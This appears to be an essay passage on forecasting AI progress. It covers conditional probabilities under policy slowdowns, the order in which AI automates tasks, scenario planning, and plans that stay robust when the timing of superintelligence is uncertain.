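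Forecasters can use physics and the history of repeated invention to judge whether some broad ability will ever exist. Policy has little effect on that unless a ban lasts for generations or a catastrophe intervenes, but it has more effect on when the ability arrives. For dates between about two and twenty years away, a forecaster should give the probability of arrival without a slowdown, the probability with a slowdown of stated length, and the chance of that slowdown. Readers who disagree about politics can then substitute their own chance of a slowdown.

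The order in which AI will automate two tasks is easier to forecast when one is part of the other. AI will probably automate programming before it automates all AI research, because AI research includes programming. Whether AI will replace lorry drivers before radiologists is harder to forecast, because neither job is part of the other and the order depends on licences, insurance and unions as well as on the technology.

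Scenarios are more useful for the form AI takes and how people use it. Whether the best models are open, which company leads and what a country allows in its schools all depend on decisions that affect one another. Anyone planning for these outcomes should write several scenarios, including at least one in which voters or governments push back successfully.

Forecasts are most uncertain for questions with no comparable past. Nobody has data on what happens after AI does most AI research, and Popper's argument applies to any ability that still needs a new idea. An agreement between two presidents is almost as hard to predict. In these cases, it may be better to look for plans that work for several possible dates than to argue about which date is most likely. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it requires superintelligence to arrive after 2027, or if it has no fallback in case superintelligence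 doesn't arrive that year. A government could follow this advice by training AI inspectors now, since it would need them under either timetable.
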